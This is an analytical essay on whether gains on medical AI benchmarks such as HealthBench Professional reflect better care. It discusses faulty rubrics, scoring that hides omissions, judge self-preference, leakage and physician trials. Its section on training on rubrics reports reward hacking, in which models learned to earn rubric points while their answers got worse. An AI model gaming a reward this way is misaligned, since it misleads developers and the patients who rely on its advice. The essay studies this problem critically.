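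Averages hide most of this. Across 18 models the mean score rose by only 2.7 points and the ranking stayed broadly the same. But the changes did not favour every model equally:

| Model | Translated version | Adapted version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.5 | 61.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.7 | 57.4 | +7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.0 | 48.5 | +1.5 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 51.7 | 51.0 | −0.7 |

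Weblab-MedLLM, which has extra training on Japanese medical texts, beats GPT-6.1 Sol by 2.0 points on the translated test but loses by 6.4 on the adapted one. Neither margin is precise with only 79 conversations, and the scores also reflect changes to some of those conversations. A Japanese clinic that relied on the translated test could still choose the wrong model. The results support the general complaint about local assumptions, but they are not evidence about tropical diseases or poorer health systems.

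### Counting faulty criteria

The Japanese physicians also found mistakes that had nothing to do with Japan:

- One criterion deducts 8 points for telling the user what to do when the ambulance arrives, which is helpful advice.
- Another awards 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines. The statement is correct.
- A rubric on postpartum depression awards 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses of an antidepressant. It also deducts 10 for recommending a changed schedule without first consulting the psychiatrist.
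- A criterion worth −7 breaks off in mid-sentence, after "Uses heavily technical terms like".
- A rubric on leg cramps awards 10 points for advising urgent care if there are signs of a blood clot, then deducts 10 for failing to advise it.

About a third of the 67 items that reviewers flagged, or about 2% of the criteria, had faults from the original benchmark. Specialists had already repaired other faulty items, so the true rate is probably a few per cent, though the 79 conversations are not a random sample of HealthBench. Outright mistakes at that rate could not by themselves explain a noise ceiling near 60. Disagreement over what belongs in a good answer would have to account for most of it.

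An automated audit by Dixit and Hosseini (2026), *Are We Grading Properly?*, gives far higher numbers. They had five models look for faults in the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. A majority of the five called 55.9% of the criteria misaligned or too rigid and 16.4% subjective, and found something missing from the rubric in 89.1% of conversations. These figures don't show how often the rubrics reward bad medicine, because the five models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty (average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault). Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) give another reason for doubt in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. They showed rubrics with and without planted faults to Claude Opus 4.8, which recognised only 18% of the sound ones as sound and diagnosed "misaligned" too often.

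Dixit and Hosseini showed that one fault in the rubrics, bundling several items into one criterion, affects scores. Some bundled criteria give full points for "at least one of the following", while others give nothing unless the answer contains every item. Splitting all of them into separate items lowered six models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one judge and 0.6 to 2.2 with another. The ranking did not change, and none of the gaps between models changed significantly. The original wording may also be right, since a patient who needs an antibiotic usually needs only one of the suitable drugs. Bundled criteria are therefore a reason to distrust the absolute score, but they give little reason to distrust a gain.

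### Minor points and dangerous errors

Because a rubric's points are added together, an answer can make up for a missing life-saving instruction by earning enough points for less important content. In the case of the man with the tight chest, the emergency call is worth 8 points, the warning signs 5 and the comparison with heartburn 4. On these criteria, an answer that leaves out the emergency call but includes the other two scores 9, one point more than an answer that includes only the call.

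| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Call emergency services now", and nothing else | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Warning signs and explanation, but no advice to call | 9 of 17 | 53% |

Raising the emergency call to 10 points, the most HealthBench allows for one criterion, puts the first reply ahead by 53% to 47%. But real rubrics are often longer. If this one had two more 3-point criteria and the second reply met both, the second reply would lead again, by 15 points to 10. Penalties are also capped at 10 points per criterion. If the positive criteria add up to 50, an answer that meets them all but makes one error worth −10 scores 80%.

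Aich and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the score an answer keeps when it fails one essential criterion but passes all the others. They also checked whether 48 expert-written rubrics for office and computing tasks gave more points to more important criteria. In 10 of them, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. However, their panel consisted of simulated experts, and the rubrics did not come from health benchmarks.

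There is a reasonable case for adding points. Partial credit separates a mediocre answer from a useless one, which helps when a developer compares models that both make mistakes. With paired criteria like the two on blood clots, an answer can also lose 20 points instead of 10 for a dangerous omission. The Japanese reviewers deleted the negative criterion in such pairs as a duplicate of the positive one, but in a long rubric, keeping both may bring the weights closer to the medical stakes.

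A dangerous error can also leave an answer's score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues took answers from OpenAI's o3, inserted one clinical error in each and scored both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional was a tie. On HealthBench the original beat the altered answer only slightly more often than chance (an AUC of 0.60), and on Professional the rubric did hardly better than guessing. Wrong doses were among the errors it caught least often. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench with two other judges, so the problem is mainly what the rubrics cover.

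These errors were artificial, and the original answers may also have contained mistakes. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches. Where the rubric scores had tied, the web checks caught about 78% of the planted errors, but they also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures harm directly. Its benchmark has 100 core cases based on questions that physicians sent to specialists, with 4,249 possible actions such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated the benefit or harm of each action. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or omits a needed one, and the error is severe only if all three physicians rated it so. The main safety measure, the share of cases with potential for severe harm, ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the models and clinical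 tools. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases. By this method, the reply that never tells the man to call for help would count as a severe failure, even if it explained heartburn well.

A harm count can still reward long answers. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and the automated marker often counted advice as missing when an answer implied it but did not state it. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models' overall results. A developer could therefore lower a model's harm rate partly by making it list more actions.

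*ClinConsensus* gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least ten of 30 criteria, about the number that physicians' answers met. This rule lowers the range of the models' scores from 39.6–52.1% to 17.8–32.9%. It prevents an answer from earning credit for a few scattered facts, but an answer can pass the threshold and still be dangerous because every criterion counts equally.

### Training on rubrics

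Developers can use rubric points as the reward in training, so that a model learns to write whatever earns them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports one example, in which the HealthBench score rose while answers got worse on the criteria that physicians had agreed on. The decline does not depend on either rubric. When two other model judges compared pairs of answers without any criteria, one chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

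A better judge during training doesn't solve this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment that used a strong judge during training. Three frontier models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-windedness, irrelevance and factual errors. Because physicians did not make these comparisons, the results show that two kinds of model judgement conflict, but don't prove that the trained model would give worse care.

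Farrow and colleagues cite more encouraging results from two projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, which trained models on rubrics written by other models and improved their HealthBench scores. The trained models had not seen the physicians' own criteria in training, so something they learned carried over to a new test. They may have learned medicine or just the habit of covering more items.

The Chinese company Baichuan used rubric scores as part of the reward for its medical model Baichuan-M2. Yan and colleagues report that its successor, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6% on LiveMedBench, which uses different cases and rubrics from HealthBench. That was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3% but well behind GPT-5.2 at 39.2%. M3 is evidently competent outside HealthBench, but measuring how much the rubric training contributed would require a version of the same model trained without it.

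The useful comparison is between the same model before and after rubric training, on a test that does not use rubrics. If blinded physicians also prefer the answers the model gives after training, the training probably helped.

### Leaked test items

HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, so they can end up in training data by accident. The files contain a distinctive string of characters that makes leaks easier to trace, but a copy without the string could still go unnoticed.

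Yan and colleagues found that 84% of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their training data ended. This could be because older cases had leaked into the training data, or because the models' medical knowledge was out of date. Letting the models look up medical information recovered much of the loss, which favours the second explanation.

Wu and colleagues tested for leakage more directly by keeping some cases private. They gave two models the public answers, and both then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern, and scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95. This is good evidence that leakage has not distorted that benchmark so far. For HealthBench, physicians could write new conversations in the same style and check whether a model scores lower on them.

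OpenAI's results are weak evidence against large-scale memorisation. The original HealthBench has been public since May 2025, yet the length-adjusted score rose by only 0.6 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If later models had memorised the rubrics, the score would probably have risen much more. Scores did rise sharply on HealthBench Professional, which has been public only since April 2026. That leaves less time for leaks but doesn't rule them out.

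### Prompts chosen because models failed them

HealthBench Professional contains 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as an ordinary sample would. The Decoder reported that about a third of its conversations come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. Favoring hard conversations makes sense because easy requests would barely separate good models. But if OpenAI used its own models to decide which conversations were hard, the selection also affects comparisons between models.

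Suppose two models are equally good overall but have different weaknesses. The developer uses the first model to pick out the hardest 20% of conversations, then makes those conversations 70% of the test, 3.5 times their natural share. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary conversations | Conversations hard for the first model | Natural mix (80:20) | Enriched test (30:70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
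| First model | 70 | 30 | 62 | 42 |
| Second model | 66 | 46 | 62 | 52 |

The second model appears to lead by 10 points only because the developer chose the test from the first model's failures. This choice puts the developer at a disadvantage when the second model is a competitor's, but it makes the developer's own next release look like progress.

GPT-5.4 had no obvious handicap at launch. It scored 48.1, compared with 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Perhaps these models mostly struggle with the same conversations, or perhaps OpenAI's lead on ordinary requests was larger than its lead on this benchmark.

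The effect matters most when OpenAI used one of the compared models to select the conversations and not the other. It could have inflated the 18.5-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, since GPT-5 or a close relative may have been among the models used. It is much less likely to explain Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, because both came out after the test. The effect could still lower Astra's score relative to Claude Fable 5's if Astra has inherited weaknesses from older OpenAI models, whereas self-preference by OpenAI's judge would raise it.

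HealthBench Hard has the same history. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the frontier models of the time scored below 32% on it. A first jump in scores on such a test is partly regression to the mean, but later gains are harder to dismiss.

Using several developers' models to choose the conversations spreads the handicap among them. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and dropped cases that scored above 50%, though Anthropic's models may have had an advantage because they weren't used in the selection. OpenAI could fix most of the problem without changing the test by publishing separate scores for the hard and ordinary conversations, along with an average that weights them by their natural proportions.

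## Checking a gain against evidence from outside the benchmark

If a new model gives better medical advice, it should also do better on questions from outside the benchmark and with different graders, and patient outcomes should eventually improve. Evidence closer to patients takes longer to collect, so most of it concerns models that developers have since replaced. The physician studies in this section do not cover GPT-6 Astra.

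### Other tests

OpenAI says it recommends HealthBench Professional partly because gains on it have been "much more predictive" of gains on other held-out tests, which OpenAI keeps separate from model development. It doesn't name those tests or give a correlation.

A weak version of this claim would be true almost automatically. From GPT-5 to Astra, the length-adjusted score rose by 18.5 points on HealthBench Professional and 0.6 points on the original HealthBench. If scores on the held-out tests also rose over that period, HealthBench Professional would predict them better than the original, whatever either benchmark measured. The claim would be more convincing if the changes in score matched in size, including any drops. GPT-5.1 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5 on HealthBench Professional, so OpenAI could report whether it also did worse on the held-out tests.

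There are also few gains to compare. The eight models in OpenAI's June table give at most seven successive gains, and a correlation of 0.8 based on seven points has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. If the held-out tests use the same judge and similar rubrics, the judge's errors would recur across tests and look like successful prediction.

Outsiders can try a small version of this check with *Medmarks*, an open collection of 30 medical benchmarks with results for 61 models. A script can verify the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, which include multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. Model judges mark the rest. A model's overall result is its win rate, roughly how often it outscores the other models, so it depends on which models are included.

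Medmarks includes two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table sets their win rates beside the scores from OpenAI's own cards.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted | 39.6 | 45.9 | +6.3 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 48.0 | 50.0 | +2.0 |
| Medmarks win rate, open-ended tasks | 62.4% | 63.9% | +1.5 |
| Medmarks win rate, verifiable tasks | 64.0% | 62.4% | −1.6 |

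Medmarks shows almost none of the 6.3-point gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. About two thirds of that gain came from shorter answers, which multiple-choice questions don't reward, so the two results are compatible. But they suggest that medical knowledge improved little between the two models. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Medmarks ran both at medium reasoning effort, which may differ from OpenAI's setting.

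According to The Decoder, OpenAI has cited Medmarks as outside support because OpenAI's models rank at the top. They do on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the verifiable tasks but eighth on the open-ended ones. Gemini may have the medical knowledge but write less useful answers. However, a small OpenAI model helped judge every open-ended benchmark in the collection, including HealthBench, so self-preference could account for some of the difference.

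The medical model Baichuan M3 shows a similar split. Its developer used rubric scores to train its predecessor, M2. On verifiable tasks, M3 scored slightly below Qwen3 235B Thinking, a general model of the same size (59.8% against 60.3%), but on open-ended tasks it led 56.8% to 51.6%. Training on rubrics would produce this pattern if it mainly taught a model to write answers that judges like, but also if it taught clinical communication, which multiple-choice questions can't measure.

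### Changing the question

Another kind of test changes details that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model still gets the answer right. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with medical questions that come with an image. The models tested are now out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method still applies.

A Microsoft Research team selected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without seeing the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, when guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the options lowered the score without images to 32%, a loss of ten questions, which is small enough to be partly chance. Replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered it to 20%, the same as guessing. GPT-5 had evidently learned which sets of options tend to go with which answers,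 perhaps from seeing the questions in training.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it mostly refused to answer. A patient would want a doctor who hasn't seen the scan to do the same, but refusing lowered the model's accuracy score.

In 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. They also found that newer models still did better than older ones under these conditions, so some of the progress was real, though smaller than the ordinary scores implied.

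HealthBench's conversations could be altered in a similar way, although they have no images or answer options to shuffle. Wu and colleagues altered the 100 cases in their harm benchmark. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but the scores of clinical products that look up medical sources before answering fell less than those of general models.

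If GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from better medical skill, it should remain after changes like these. A developer could test this by having physicians alter a few hundred HealthBench Professional conversations and running both models on the old and new versions. Some of the changes should call for a different reply, because a model can also give stable answers by ignoring important information. For example, it would be wrong to give the man with the tight chest the same reply after he mentions that he takes a blood thinner.

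### Two blinded comparisons, two winners

Clinicians who read two answers without a rubric can notice faults that nobody listed in advance. Blinded US physicians compared general models with OpenEvidence, a product that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, in two June 2026 studies that reached opposite conclusions.

The first study, published in *Nature Medicine* by a team led by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health, compared three general models with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports that the general models did better on exam questions, on HealthBench and on 100 queries from the hospital's doctors. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) then found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and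 completeness.

| | Oermann's team | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | Doctors using a GPT tool at NYU Langone | Doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to the question's specialty |
| Method | Rated each answer from 1 to 4 | Chose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
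| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | +24.7 on accuracy |
| General models' results | 3.52 to 3.62 | −21.1 to −1.5 on accuracy |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are win differences, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. Ties were common. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 15%, and rated the other 40% as ties.

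Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the reversal can't be due to newer general models. Gemini had the highest rating in the first study and did worse than OpenEvidence in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, since companies often update such products.

Another likely cause is that each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and ask it those things. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston teaching institute and had no part in the first study, says he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Queries sampled from OpenEvidence would then contain more lookups, and those from a general chatbot would contain more tricky cases.

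Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused Oermann's team of not disclosing one, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their interests as the rules required. OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the second study's data collection and paid the physicians, as Spichak reports, although none of the authors works for the company. Feng and colleagues have released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can at least check the analysis.

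The disagreement extends to HealthBench itself. Oermann's team used a panel of three AI models to mark answers to 500 HealthBench items, and GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 against 62.6 for OpenEvidence. When Feng and colleagues showed physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence was the only system that won more often than it lost, by 14.1 points on accuracy. OpenEvidence therefore trailed under model judges but led under physicians, though the two studies used different samples and partly different models. The 88.0 is far above the 60.7 that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.2 before length adjustment, so Oermann's team must have scored the test differently.

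The model judges don't seem to be the whole cause of the reversal. Feng and colleagues gave three of them the same pairs of answers as the physicians, without a rubric, and the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5's rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', partly because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians liked least. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.47. Pooling the three judges gave −0.07, which is almost no agreement. With only four systems to rank, one or two swaps in the order change these correlations a lot.

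#### Physicians also reward length

Blinded physicians are an imperfect reference too. In the second study, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain some of its poor result. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

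The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and compare them on five qualities, which is too little time to look anything up. Their accuracy ratings therefore reflect whether an answer seemed accurate to a specialist, and a fuller answer may seem more accurate. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers agreed about three quarters of the time, but weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking.

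OpenAI's length adjustment assumes that readers would rather not have the extra text. If specialists prefer the longer of two answers, the adjustment may take away points for something they value. But they may prefer it only because they had two minutes and no patient waiting. A developer could test which explanation is right by asking physicians to make a decision using the answers, then timing them and grading the decision.

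Neither study tests whether a newer model is better than its predecessor, which is what a reported gain is supposed to show. To test that, physicians would have to compare two successive models' answers to the same questions without knowing which model wrote which. The answers would also have to be similar in length, or there would have to be enough pairs to analyse long and short answers separately.

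### What "better than physicians" means

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Clinicians, it compared the product with doctors on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 working inside the product scored 59.0, and the doctors' answers scored 43.7. TechTarget quotes OpenAI as saying that the doctors wrote answers only for tasks in their own specialty.

A gap of 15.3 points is much too large to be chance. It means the product's answers earned more of the points that other physicians had put in the rubrics. An answer that just told the man with the tight chest to call emergency services scored only 47%, yet few doctors would call it bad care. Doctors also normally treat people by asking a question, looking at the patient, and then asking another, rather than by writing one complete reply.

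Most of the gap with the doctors also comes from the product, not the model. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, only 4.4 points above the doctors. The clinical workspace, which includes search of medical sources, added another 10.9 points. The two model generations from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 12.4. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the workspace's advantage comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

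Physicians can compare answers directly, without a rubric. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports such a comparison for the free version of ChatGPT. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel then compared these with replies from several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on every criterion, and found that it missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed information less often.

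This comparison is more useful to a reader of a system card than either OpenEvidence study, because it includes successive models from the same developer. But OpenAI doesn't describe it as blinded, and a chatbot's reply is usually easy to recognise. Completeness was one of the criteria, so longer answers may have had an advantage too. OpenAI also chose the conversations and reported the results itself.

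GPT-5.5 Instant did better than physicians in OpenAI's June comparison but worse on HealthBench Professional, where it scored 38.4 to the physicians' 43.7 in OpenAI's August card. These results can both be true because the June comparison used representative conversations, while HealthBench Professional consists mostly of difficult tasks from clinicians. Anyone reporting that AI "beats doctors" at health questions therefore needs to specify which kind of questions were tested.

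In the same announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant performs about as well as its frontier models on an aggregate of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. In OpenAI's model cards, however, the full GPT-5.5 leads Instant by 13.4 points on HealthBench Professional. The two scores come from different tables, so the exact gap is unreliable, but differences in settings would have to be very large to explain all of it. Instant probably made up for the gap on the other tests in the aggregate. An average over several health tests can hide a large weakness in one of them.

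#### Emergency cases from an older model

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave a model the records of 76 real emergency patients. They used a simpler measure, counting an answer as right if the list of possible diagnoses contained the correct one or something very close. At the first assessment, when doctors know least, the model was right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates. The reviewers didn't know whether a diagnosis came from the model or a physician.

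The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which is several generations old. Current models probably do at least as well, but the result shows little else about them. The model succeeded on 51 of the 76 cases, compared with 38 to 42 for the physicians. Its lead over the lower physician score is clear, but its nine-case lead over the higher one could be chance unless the model and the physicians mostly failed on the same patients.

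A good list of diagnoses can also lead to too many tests. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary testing that could do more harm than good. A measure that only checks whether the right diagnosis is on the list doesn't penalize unnecessary testing, and neither does a rubric that lacks a penalty for it.

### People using the model

All of these studies assess answers that a model produced alone, which OpenEvidence says doesn't match how people use such tools. TechTarget reports that the company attached this caveat to its own results, in which its newest model outscored Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash on HealthBench Professional and three other tests. OpenEvidence considers an answer good if it helps a physician make a better decision.

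Wu and colleagues measured that in a randomised study. They recruited 101 US generalist physicians and gave each of them six cases from the harm benchmark. For two cases, the physicians could use only conventional resources. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked, including AI products. The order varied between physicians. The physicians wrote a management plan for each case, and the benchmark's automated marker scored the 606 plans.

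Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. The researchers randomly assigned which physicians could use AI on which cases, so the improvement is good evidence that access to it helped. The difference was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more thorough anyway.

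The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the best models working alone. The physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the chatbot, and many left out some of its good recommendations. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4's answers. The physicians and the model evidently each had good ideas that the other lacked.

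A benchmark gain changes a patient's care only if the model recommends something the physician would not have thought of and the physician adopts it. Suppose a new model makes 10 more useful recommendations per 100 cases, and physicians would have thought of four of those themselves. If they adopt half of the remaining six, care changes in three cases. A model with a smaller gain could help patients more if it improved on the things that physicians tend to forget.

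Physicians may also be right to leave out some recommendations. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, told Spichak that following every recommendation OpenEvidence makes for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources. The specialists who rated actions for the harm benchmark considered only medical harm to the patient, so a plan full of low-value tests lost fewer points than it would under a measure that also counted cost and time.

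Physicians follow AI in other situations. Fortune describes a study published in December 2025 in which 67% of the physicians who first recommended against a treatment changed their minds after an AI suggested the opposite. It may be easier to change a physician's yes-or-no decision than to get one to add an item to a written plan. If physicians change their decisions that readily, a model's rare dangerous errors matter more than its average score.

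#### The product people actually use

Benchmark runs usually bypass the app that doctors and patients use. Wu and colleagues entered about a tenth of their cases into clinical AI products by hand. Whenever they had results both with and without the app, the app did worse. They ran the two kinds of test up to two months apart, so updates could explain some of the difference, but the result is still a reason to test the app as well as the model.

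OpenAI has two kinds of evidence from its products. Before it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations in their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder. That rate is encouraging, but it can't confirm an improvement because there is no matching figure for an earlier model. Busy doctors may also miss what an answer leaves out.

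The second kind does measure a change. OpenAI automatically monitors ChatGPT's health answers for possible factual errors. In June it reported that the share of responses with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months, a period that included the release of GPT-5.5 Instant. The figure covers so many real questions that chance can't explain the fall. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the new model caused it, since OpenAI may have changed the search function or the mix of questions may have shifted. The monitor also checks for false statements, so it can miss an answer that leaves out advice to call emergency services. Most of the severe errors in the harm benchmark were omissions of this sort.

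#### Patients are not physicians

A physician who asks a chatbot about a patient knows which facts matter, but the man with the tight chest may not. He might call it indigestion and leave out that it has lasted an hour, or that he takes pills for his blood pressure. In a benchmark, somebody has already written his message, so a model that is excellent at answering complete questions can score well even if it is poor at asking for missing facts. The randomised study can't settle whether this happens with patients, because all the participants were doctors.

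To test a gain with members of the public, researchers would give each person a situation described in everyday terms, without hints about what is important. They would randomly assign people to the old model, the new model or whatever they would normally use, and let those with a model talk to it in their own words. They would then compare what people decide to do, such as call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay at home. Running both models alone on the same situations would show how much of the benchmark gain is lost when people use them.

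### Patient outcomes

In July 2026, Spichak found a lack of data linking these tools to clinical outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told him that there was "insufficient evidence to claim that any of these systems" would improve outcomes. Linking a change in benchmark score to a change in outcomes is harder still, because it requires outcome data for several models with different scores.

Rodman doubts that this is a fair demand of products like OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which he regards as reference works. Nobody expects proof that a medical textbook saves lives. That defence works for looking up a drug dose, but less well for a chatbot that directly tells a patient whether to go to hospital, or for a company that presents a higher score as progress in health.

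The most direct test would randomly assign clinics, or individual patients who consent, to either the old model or the new one inside the same product, with the same screen, instructions and search tools. Keeping these the same is essential because the workspace in ChatGPT for Clinicians added 10.9 points without a change of model. Neither doctors nor patients would know which model they had. The researchers would decide in advance what to count, such as missed emergencies, unplanned hospital admissions within 30 days, harmful drug errors and unnecessary tests.

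Such a trial is feasible for large effects and very expensive for small ones. If a serious event happens to 2% of patients and the new model halves that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the new model only lowers the rate to 1.8%, the trial would need about 73,000 in each group. Assigning whole clinics to one model would raise both numbers, because patients at the same clinic resemble one another. A gain of a few points on HealthBench Professional could easily correspond to an effect as small as the second one, or to none.

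A single trial comparing two models would show whether the newer one is better for patients, but not whether the benchmark score predicted this, because the models would also differ in many other ways. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate measures, such as a blood test that stands in for survival. Researchers trust a surrogate after a series of trials has shown that larger improvements in it accompany larger improvements in survival. The equivalent test for a health benchmark would be to randomise patients among perhaps five or six models with clearly different scores, or to pool several trials of successive models.

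Without waiting for all of that, a developer can mark the answers that patients and doctors receive during a trial against rubrics like those in HealthBench Professional, with physicians writing the criteria before anyone knows how the patient fared. If high-scoring answers were followed by fewer missed emergencies among patients who were equally ill at the start, the score would have some connection to health. If they weren't, it would be worth finding out which criteria had earned the points.
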